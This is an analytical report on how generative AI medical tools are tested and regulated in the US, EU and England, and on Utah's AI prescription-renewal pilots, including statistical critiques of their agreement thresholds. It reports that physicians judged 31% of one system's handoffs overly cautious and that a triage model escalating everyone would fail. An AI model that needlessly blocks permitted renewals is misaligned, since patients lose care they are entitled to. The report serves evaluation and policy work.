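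The FDA suggests ten areas for testing. One is robustness, which includes repeated runs, paraphrases, changes in the order of the input and long conversations. Another is whether the application escalates too little or too much, so a model that sent everyone to the emergency department would do badly. Others include performance across dialects and levels of literacy, and whether the model detects implausible values. The developer would test the finished application as patients or clinicians will use it, against acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The graders, whether people or language models, would be independent of both the developer and the company behind the underlying model.

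What the paper calls clinical confirmation would follow these tests. The options are past patient records, silent running, actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and a prospective study, which not every device would need. When a question has no single correct answer, FDA suggests comparing the application with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician.

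None of this is in force. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency's web page for the paper, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set expectations for evidence. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the paper doesn't specify what level of evidence each level of risk requires, and that formal policy could be months or years away. Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that acceptance criteria should follow from a developer's requirements for its product, but that the paper doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for a model whose outputs vary.

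The most disputed idea may be for FDA to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device companies, strongly supports this because monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz notes that FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

Monitoring a triage model by reviewing a random sample of its outputs would reveal few missed emergencies. Suppose 2% of messages describe emergencies, and the application under-triages one emergency in 50. Clinicians who review 200 random outputs a month would see about four emergencies a month and one missed emergency a year. They would need to review emergencies at a much higher rate than other cases, and to look for missed ones among patients who later went to hospital.

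### Planned updates

A developer can ask FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The developer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new submission for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan describes the intended changes, how the developer will test them and what results they must reach. For the triage model, the plan might allow a new model version if the application under-triages no more than 2 of 300 stored emergencies and passes the same paraphrase tests as before.

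Such a plan is the closest thing in US rules to a binding acceptance threshold, but the developer proposes the number and FDA decides whether to accept it. The plan works best when the developer controls the model. An outside supplier may change the model on its own schedule, and in a discussion paper, FDA asks what contracts or technical controls would help developers detect such changes. Until that question is answered, hospitals need their own checks for drift.

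### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A model that sorts emergencies would probably be in class IIb or III. For all three classes, a notified body (an organisation that national authorities designate to assess devices) must examine the evidence before the product goes on sale.

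The manufacturer must submit a clinical evaluation and must specify and justify how much clinical evidence is enough for the intended purpose. EU guidance from 2020 divides this evidence into three parts. For the triage model, the developer would show that the urgency levels correspond to patients' real need for care, that the software produces the right level from a given input, and that it does so for the intended patients in actual use. The regulation also requires repeatable and reliable performance in line with the intended use, but it doesn't specify how many identical runs must agree.

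The AI Act adds more explicit duties for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires developers to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life and to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors and inconsistencies, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. An invariance test with misspelled messages would be good evidence of robustness, but a developer may choose other evidence. One company could set its threshold for under-triage at 2% and another at 10%, and each would have to persuade its notified body that the figure suits the product.

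These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them so that the necessary standards and support would be ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment is now law. The duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The Act lists emergency patient triage among the stand-alone uses. According to the trade site MedDeviceGuide, this covers triage algorithms that are not certified as medical devices, so the earlier date would apply to them. Until then, most requirements come from medical device law.

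Industry associations had asked for a single route through device law. Negotiators rejected this in the final agreement, and according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most AI-enabled devices will have to comply with both device law and the AI Act, with a possible exception for some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves. The AI Act has its own version of a change plan for systems that keep learning after release. Changes don't require a new assessment if the developer defined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

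### The English safety case

In England, a triage application is normally a medical device too, and its manufacturer must register it with the national medicines and devices regulator. The health service adds two standards, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that deploys the system. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes both as mandatory and lists clinical decision support among the systems they cover. They therefore also apply to software that would be exempt from device rules in the United States.

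Manufacturers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, as NHS England explains. The officer is a clinician with training in risk management. The main documents are a plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report, which argues from the evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. An entry in the hazard log for the triage model might look like this:

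| Part of the entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The application rates a heart attack as "routine" |
| Possible cause | The patient misspells or plays down the chest pain |
| Effect | Treatment starts hours too late |
| Control | A nurse reads every message that mentions the chest, arm or jaw |
| Evidence | Test of 300 messages about heart attacks, each with and without spelling mistakes |
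| Remaining risk | The patient mentions only nausea, so no nurse reads the message |

The manufacturer chose the test in this example. DCB0129 requires evidence that the controls work, but not invariance tests or a particular flip rate, and the manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A good safety case can still be more useful to a hospital than an accuracy score, because it connects each test to a way a patient could be harmed. It also shows which controls depend on people, such as the nurse here, who may start to skim the messages after a few quiet months.

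The hospital then has to write its own safety case under DCB0160, since the manufacturer can't know how many nurses are on duty or who reads messages at night. In *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (2026), Shahidipour, a regulatory specialist at NHS England, explains these duties to organisations that deploy such systems and compares the DCB standards with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks.

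The people who approve the safety case usually work for the organisation that wrote it, which is the arrangement's weakness. NHS England does review some products itself. Under the supplier requirements in its *Clinical Safety*, the Clinical Safety Group issues an authority to release only after reviewing and signing off the plan, safety case and hazard log. NHS England is reviewing both standards, so they may soon change. A consultation on them closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

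NHS England issued separate guidance in April 2025 on AI note-taking, which it calls ambient scribing. Hospitals and suppliers have to follow the same two safety standards. A tool that generates summaries is likely to be a medical device, while one that only transcribes speech may not be. The guidance sets no limit on the number of invented statements or omissions, so each hospital has to decide how many are acceptable.

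### What hospitals add

Regulatory approval doesn't show that a triage model works for a particular hospital's patients. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on using AI responsibly. ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* lists local validation and monitoring among the guidance's recommendations. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, also list reporting safety events and assessing risk and bias, and note that the guidance is not binding.

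To validate the triage model locally, the hospital could begin with a few hundred of its own messages that nurses have already sorted. It would run the application silently, compare its answers with the nurses' and examine every emergency it missed. The hospital would also check local details that a developer can't test, such as whether "same day" is a safe answer at 6 p.m. on a Friday.

In 2026 the Joint Commission began certifying hospitals for responsible use of AI, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published playbooks to accompany the certification, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman explains that the certification covers a hospital's governance and doesn't evaluate individual AI products or uses. A certified hospital should have a committee that reviews a triage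 model, for example, but certification isn't evidence that the model can recognize a stroke.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the groups believe developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Their argument is reasonable for tests that need access to the model or thousands of cases. But developers don't have each hospital's patients or staff, so local tests would still be needed even if developers were responsible.

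Specialists have also begun to write frameworks for their own fields. For intensive care, Yeh, Shih and colleagues (2026) developed IMPACT and sought agreement on it from experts in several countries (*The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*). Studies of this kind assess content validity, meaning whether experts consider the items relevant and complete. A common measure is the share of experts who rate an item as relevant, so if 18 of 20 do, the item scores 0.90. A high score is a good reason to include the item in an audit, but it doesn't show that applications that do well on the item harm fewer patients. Showing that would require comparing the applications' results on the item with patient outcomes.

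### Fixed thresholds or judgment by intended use

If a national regulator allowed triage applications to under-triage at most 5% of emergencies, developers could no longer choose a lenient limit or choose one after seeing their results. Buyers could also compare products, which is why Innolitics likes the idea of a common exam. Small clinics would probably benefit most, because they can't do the test themselves. To show with 95% confidence that the under-triage rate is below 5%, a clinic would need 59 different emergencies with no misses, which would take more than a year to collect at one emergency a week.

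However, the rate depends on the test cases. An application that misses 2% of textbook emergencies and 30% of subtle ones would miss 4.8% overall and pass if a tenth of the cases were subtle, but would miss 7.6% and fail if a fifth were. A national threshold therefore needs a national test set, which the regulator would have to keep secret and renew. Otherwise the questions could end up in the training data, a problem that the FDA's discussion paper also raises about public benchmarks.

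The same under-triage rate can also mean very different amounts of harm. At a rate of 5%, a clinic that receives 10,000 messages a month, 50 of them emergencies, would miss two or three emergencies a month. An emergency department with 10,000 patients, 2,000 of them emergencies, would miss 100. The regulator would need a second limit for unnecessary referrals, because an application that always answers "emergency" never under-triages anyone. The right balance between the two limits depends on how far patients have to travel and how crowded the emergency department is.

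Differences like these are the best argument for judging each application by its intended use. Business groups also tend to prefer this approach. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) supports scaling risk assessment to how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. The Chamber represents device manufacturers and model developers, who would have more room to negotiate without a fixed number. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on FDA's paper and describes their advice as varied.

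Case-by-case judgment can also hold two similar products to different standards, and outsiders may never learn what either had to achieve. Regulators could reduce this problem without choosing one threshold for every use. They could fix the test method, including the minimum number of separate emergencies, the repeated runs and the paraphrases, and require developers to publish their thresholds before testing. A fixed threshold makes most sense for a narrow task with an agreed right answer, such as renewing a prescription, for which Utah has set one.

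## Utah's agreement thresholds for renewing prescriptions

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI system made by the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The state has a similar agreement with Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric medicines. In both pilots, physicians check every decision at first and only a sample later.

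According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must also agree with Legion's system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. National regulators have so far avoided setting acceptance thresholds of this kind.

### What the state waived

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorize prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such rules for a limited time to test a product. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* lists exceptions to the state's laws on licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing.

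The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". For 12 months, the state's licensing division won't act against Doctronic for practising without a licence, or against a physician whose name appears on a renewal but who never dealt with the patient. Injured patients can still sue, federal law still applies, and the Office can cancel the agreement at any time for any reason. The federal government decides whether the system counts as a medical device, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

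Doctronic's own terms of service made the right to sue look less secure. They claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of \$200 or six months of fees. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

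A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. Doctronic's system compares the photograph with records from Surescripts, a network that shows which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. The system then asks what the medicine is for and whether it works, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new medicine or change a treatment plan, and it may renew each medicine only a limited number of times before the patient has to see a clinician.

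The system must pass the case to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if other information conflicts, or if the patient may have a complication from the medicine. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The list of 192 permitted drugs excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

Legion's system covers fewer drugs, mainly maintenance treatments such as SSRIs for depression and anxiety. It is not allowed to renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must stop and hand the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy.

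Each of these stops would make a good directional test. An auditor could submit an invented request that should go through, add that the patient is pregnant, and check that the system calls a clinician. Measuring agreement on real requests barely tests the stops, because few of the first 250 patients are likely to be pregnant or manic.

### 250 patients, not 250 per drug class

Schedule B of Doctronic's agreement sets out three phases, and Legion's are similar:

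| Phase | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physicians check each renewal before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 patients | First 250 requests, more than 98% agreement |
| 2. Physicians check each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, more than 99% agreement |
| 3. Physicians check a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month |

Doctronic's 250 patients are therefore a total across all drugs, and Schedule B doesn't require 250 for each drug class. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by the Stanford health-law scholar Michelle Mello, gives the same interpretation. The drug list has at least nine classes, so 250 per class would have meant checking at least 2,250 renewals.

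Many drugs may go unchecked in Phase 1. If each of the 250 patients renewed one drug, and all 192 drugs were equally popular, about 52 would not come up. In practice the number would be higher because a few common drugs account for many prescriptions, although patients who renew several drugs would lower it somewhat.

Schedule B also sets no pass mark for its three Phase 1 benchmarks, which are how many requests the system approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy without a technical failure. The Office can therefore decide what is good enough after seeing the results, which an acceptance threshold is meant to prevent.

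### How strict is 98% of 250?

Exactly 98% of 250 is 245, so "more than 98%" means at least 246 agreements and at most four disagreements. If physicians agree with the system on a share $a$ of all requests in the long run, and the requests are independent, its chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{250}{k}(1-a)^k\, a^{250-k}$$

The second stage allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000, and the same formula applies with the numbers changed.

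| True agreement | Passes the first 250 | Passes the next 1,000 | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | almost never | almost never |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

The first stage does not reliably screen out systems that fall below the standard. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% passes about one time in eight. A system that passes with four disagreements has an observed disagreement rate of 1.6%, but the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 3.6%.

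The second stage is much stricter and would stop nearly every system with 98% agreement. But by then patients receive the medicines before a physician reviews the decision, so mistakes can't always be caught in time. Utah uses the weaker test in the first stage, when physicians can still catch them. Swapping the two stages' sample sizes would fix this but would require 750 more advance checks.

The chance of passing also depends on whether a system can be retested after it fails. If a system with 98% agreement were allowed a second attempt with 250 new requests, its chance of passing the first stage would rise from 44% to 68%. An auditor should count every attempt, including those made with earlier versions of the system.

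### No serious harm in 250 cases

Agreement covers all kinds of decisions, most of them harmless. A regulator will care more about the rare renewal that puts someone in hospital, and probably none will turn up in the first 250 cases. If the probability of such an error is $p$ per case, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

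$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if 250 cases contain no serious errors, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of serious errors is 3/250, or 1.2%. That would be about one patient in 83, an unacceptable rate for routine refills. Another 1,000 cases without a serious error would lower the bound to 0.24%. Showing that serious errors occur less than once in 10,000 renewals would take about 30,000 cases without one.

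The bound is much looser for any single group of drugs. Doctronic's list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners that can cause dangerous bleeding. If ten of the 250 patients take one of them and all ten renewals are fine, the error rate for blood thinners could still be 26%. (The exact formula is needed here, because the rule of three is too rough for such small numbers.)

Counting harm in Phase 1 can also mislead, because a physician can stop the system's recommendations before they reach the pharmacy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, states that the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. This is encouraging about the physicians and the system together, but to evaluate the system alone, the Office needs to know how many recommendations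 would have caused serious harm if nobody had stopped them.

Doctronic rated each disagreement between its system and its physicians on a published scale of medical risk, and the worst rating was "minor-to-moderate risk". Nobody rated the cases in which the system and the physician made the same mistake, because those weren't disagreements.

### The first results

The state published data from the first five months in May. These are the main figures, as reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*:

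| The system's decision | Share of all cases | Physicians agreed | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | 91% | 9% wanted more information, such as laboratory results |
| Pass to a physician | 28% | 69% | 31% found this overly cautious |

The percentages in the last two columns are shares of each row. Across both rows, physicians agreed with the system in about 85% of cases (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69).

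A system that renewed every prescription would have done nearly as well, matching the physicians in about 74% of cases. This assumes that the physicians would have renewed the prescriptions in the "overly cautious" cases. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, is about 0.61.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives 97% as the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the cases where the first wanted more information, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. Suppose the first physician accepts 91 of 100 renewals and the second accepts six of the other nine, which makes 97. If the second had also reviewed the 91 and objected to five, both would have approved only 86.

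Press accounts of the data give no case counts, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If there were 200 cases, 144 would be recommended renewals, and the 95% confidence interval around the 91% would run from about 85% to 95%. Even the top of that range is well below Legion's threshold. Doctronic never had to meet that threshold, and its system handles a much wider range of drugs, so the result doesn't show that it failed. But it suggests that 98% will be hard to reach if physicians count every request for another laboratory result as a disagreement.

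The state welcomed the caution and wrote that it was in no rush to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Tuning the system would make it a different application, so the 91% figure would no longer apply and the count of 250 patients should start again.

In August, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in Phase 1. If Doctronic entered Phase 2 at the same rates, with one request per patient, the system would send about 720 renewals to pharmacies for the next 1,000 patients. A reviewing physician would have wanted more information before about 65 of these renewals, and two physicians in a row would have wanted it before about 22.

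Accounts of Phase 2 also differ. Schedule B requires physicians to review every decision, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the 10% figure may be a change rather than a mistake. If so, physicians would review about 100 of the 1,000 patients' cases instead of all of them.

### When the physician and the system are both wrong

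Physician agreement is a weak reference standard in Utah because the physicians neither judge each request independently nor have all the facts. The physicians behind the 91% agreement rate work with Doctronic, which needs good results to move to the next phase. They also see the system's recommendation before they decide, and clinicians tend to accept a model's advice even when it is wrong. The state has started an independent review, which should address the conflict of interest but will not fix the influence of the system's recommendation unless the new reviewers decide before seeing it.

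The problem of missing facts is harder to fix. The physicians used the information the system had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. Suppose a hospital stopped a patient's blood-pressure medicine last month because of kidney trouble, and the patient forgets to mention it. The system recommends a renewal, and the physician sees nothing alarming in the history and agrees, so the case counts as a success.

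It is also unclear how much agreement to expect. If two physicians agree on only 95% of renewals, a system as good as a physician would also score about 95%, and it would pass Legion's first stage about one time in 200. In State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, officials report that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other, but they give no figures. We can't estimate the usual rate of agreement between physicians from the second reviews either, because those reviewers saw only disputed cases, where doctors are bound to agree less often.

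An agreement rate also treats all disagreements alike. One system might disagree with physicians on eight requests out of 250, each time because it recommended a check-up that the physician thought unnecessary. Another might disagree on only one, because it renewed an antidepressant for a patient who was becoming manic. The first system would fail Legion's threshold and the second would easily pass. A second limit on dangerous renewals would help, such as none in the first 250, alongside a looser limit on excess caution.

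Two outside physicians could address all these problems at fairly low cost by each deciding the same random sample of requests, with the patient's full record and without seeing the system's answer. Comparing their decisions with each other would give the missing baseline, and comparing both with the system's would show whether it does worse. The sample would have to include cases in which Doctronic's physician agreed with the system, because both may have made the same mistake.

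### The Medical Licensing Board asks for a suspension

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Their main medical argument was that each refill is a medical decision and a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep getting refills without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

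The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed physician still approves every renewal. It also lists the questions the system has to ask, which cover most of what the Board wanted a refill to involve. The state concludes that the pilot already operates "at the standard of care".

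That answers the demand for an immediate suspension well, because a physician decides every patient's case in Phase 1 either way. It doesn't settle the Board's wider objection, which is about what happens when physicians are less involved. Asking about side effects also doesn't reveal whether a patient looks unwell or a better drug has become available. Even if it did, the system is only allowed to renew the existing treatment or hand the case over.

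The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the Board in June. It urged the Board to press for strong safeguards, continued physician oversight and consistency with established standards of practice, rather than simply repeating the call for a suspension. By August the Office and the Board had set up a joint working group. The state's slides list changes to the pilot: outside validation of the data, clearer terms on liability, stricter requirements on health records, and the removal of one drug.

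An outside adversarial test found potential vulnerabilities to hostile users, but the Office judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

### Should the system see the patient's record?

Critics of the pilot also objected that the system could renew a prescription without seeing the patient's health record. Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but a record from the patient's doctor may also show falling kidney function, a new pregnancy, a diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug.

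In its memorandum of 6 May, the Office takes this concern seriously but argues that ordinary care often does no better. Doctors covering for colleagues approve refills from a queue with little review, and telehealth companies renew prescriptions for people whose records they have never seen. Pharmacists in Utah can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization. The Office concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist or emergency doctor meets the patient, and because old records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic handles.

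The Office considered three options:

| Option | Rule | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A | No renewal without a health record or a free telehealth visit | Shuts out patients who have no accessible record and decline the visit |
| B | Recommend the record or the visit, and note why a patient declines | Some renewals still go ahead without a record |
| C | No change | Leaves the information gap as it is |

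It recommended B, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose the most under A. Access also affects safety, since patients who run out of medicine can be harmed. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 American deaths a year are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed. But according to the Office's own status page from the spring, there was no robust evidence yet that the pilot helps, so nobody knows how many missed doses it would prevent.

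The weakest part of the case for B is the claim that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a record would matter most. The list includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, although the memorandum describes it as free of drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The memorandum also gives kidney and thyroid tests as examples of what a record would add.

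The memorandum also proposes extra safeguards for several listed drugs. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, have current laboratory values on file, and see a physician after about 90 days. Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. This is presumably the drug the state later removed.

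These rules amount to option A for the riskiest drugs and option B for the rest. That is a better policy than either option alone, because someone renewing an allergy tablet faces little added risk if the system never sees a record. The memorandum's other argument for B, that a physician reviews every renewal in Phase 1, is weaker because the physician has the same gaps in information as the system and Phase 1 is meant to be temporary.

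### Starting with fewer patients

Staged release limits how many people a faulty system can reach before someone notices. How well this works depends on the last stage, which has no end date and covers the most patients. Reviewing a random 5–10% of renewals would miss most rare errors, just as reviewing a random sample of triage outputs would miss most under-triaged emergencies. Physicians would do better to check every blood thinner renewal and very few renewals of vitamins, which are also on the list.

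Utah's newest pilot moves faster through the early stages. In September the state allowed Nolla Health's AI system to issue initial prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample.

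Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% would pass Legion's first stage only about 3% of the time. But a lower standard is defensible for Nolla's system, though it would not be for flecainide, because the system chooses from treatments approved in advance, it doesn't handle severe acne, and the likely harm from a mistake is irritated skin.

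The state has more such decisions to make, as its slides mention about 40 new proposals. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that outside evaluators are joining the programme. The stage sizes so far (100, 250, 500 and 1,000) look like round numbers rather than calculated ones. The state could use the rule of three to calculate them. If it would accept a bad reaction in 3% of patients using an acne cream, 100 clean cases are enough to begin with. It would need 3,000 clean cases for blood thinners alone if it would accept a serious error in no more than one in 1,000 renewals.
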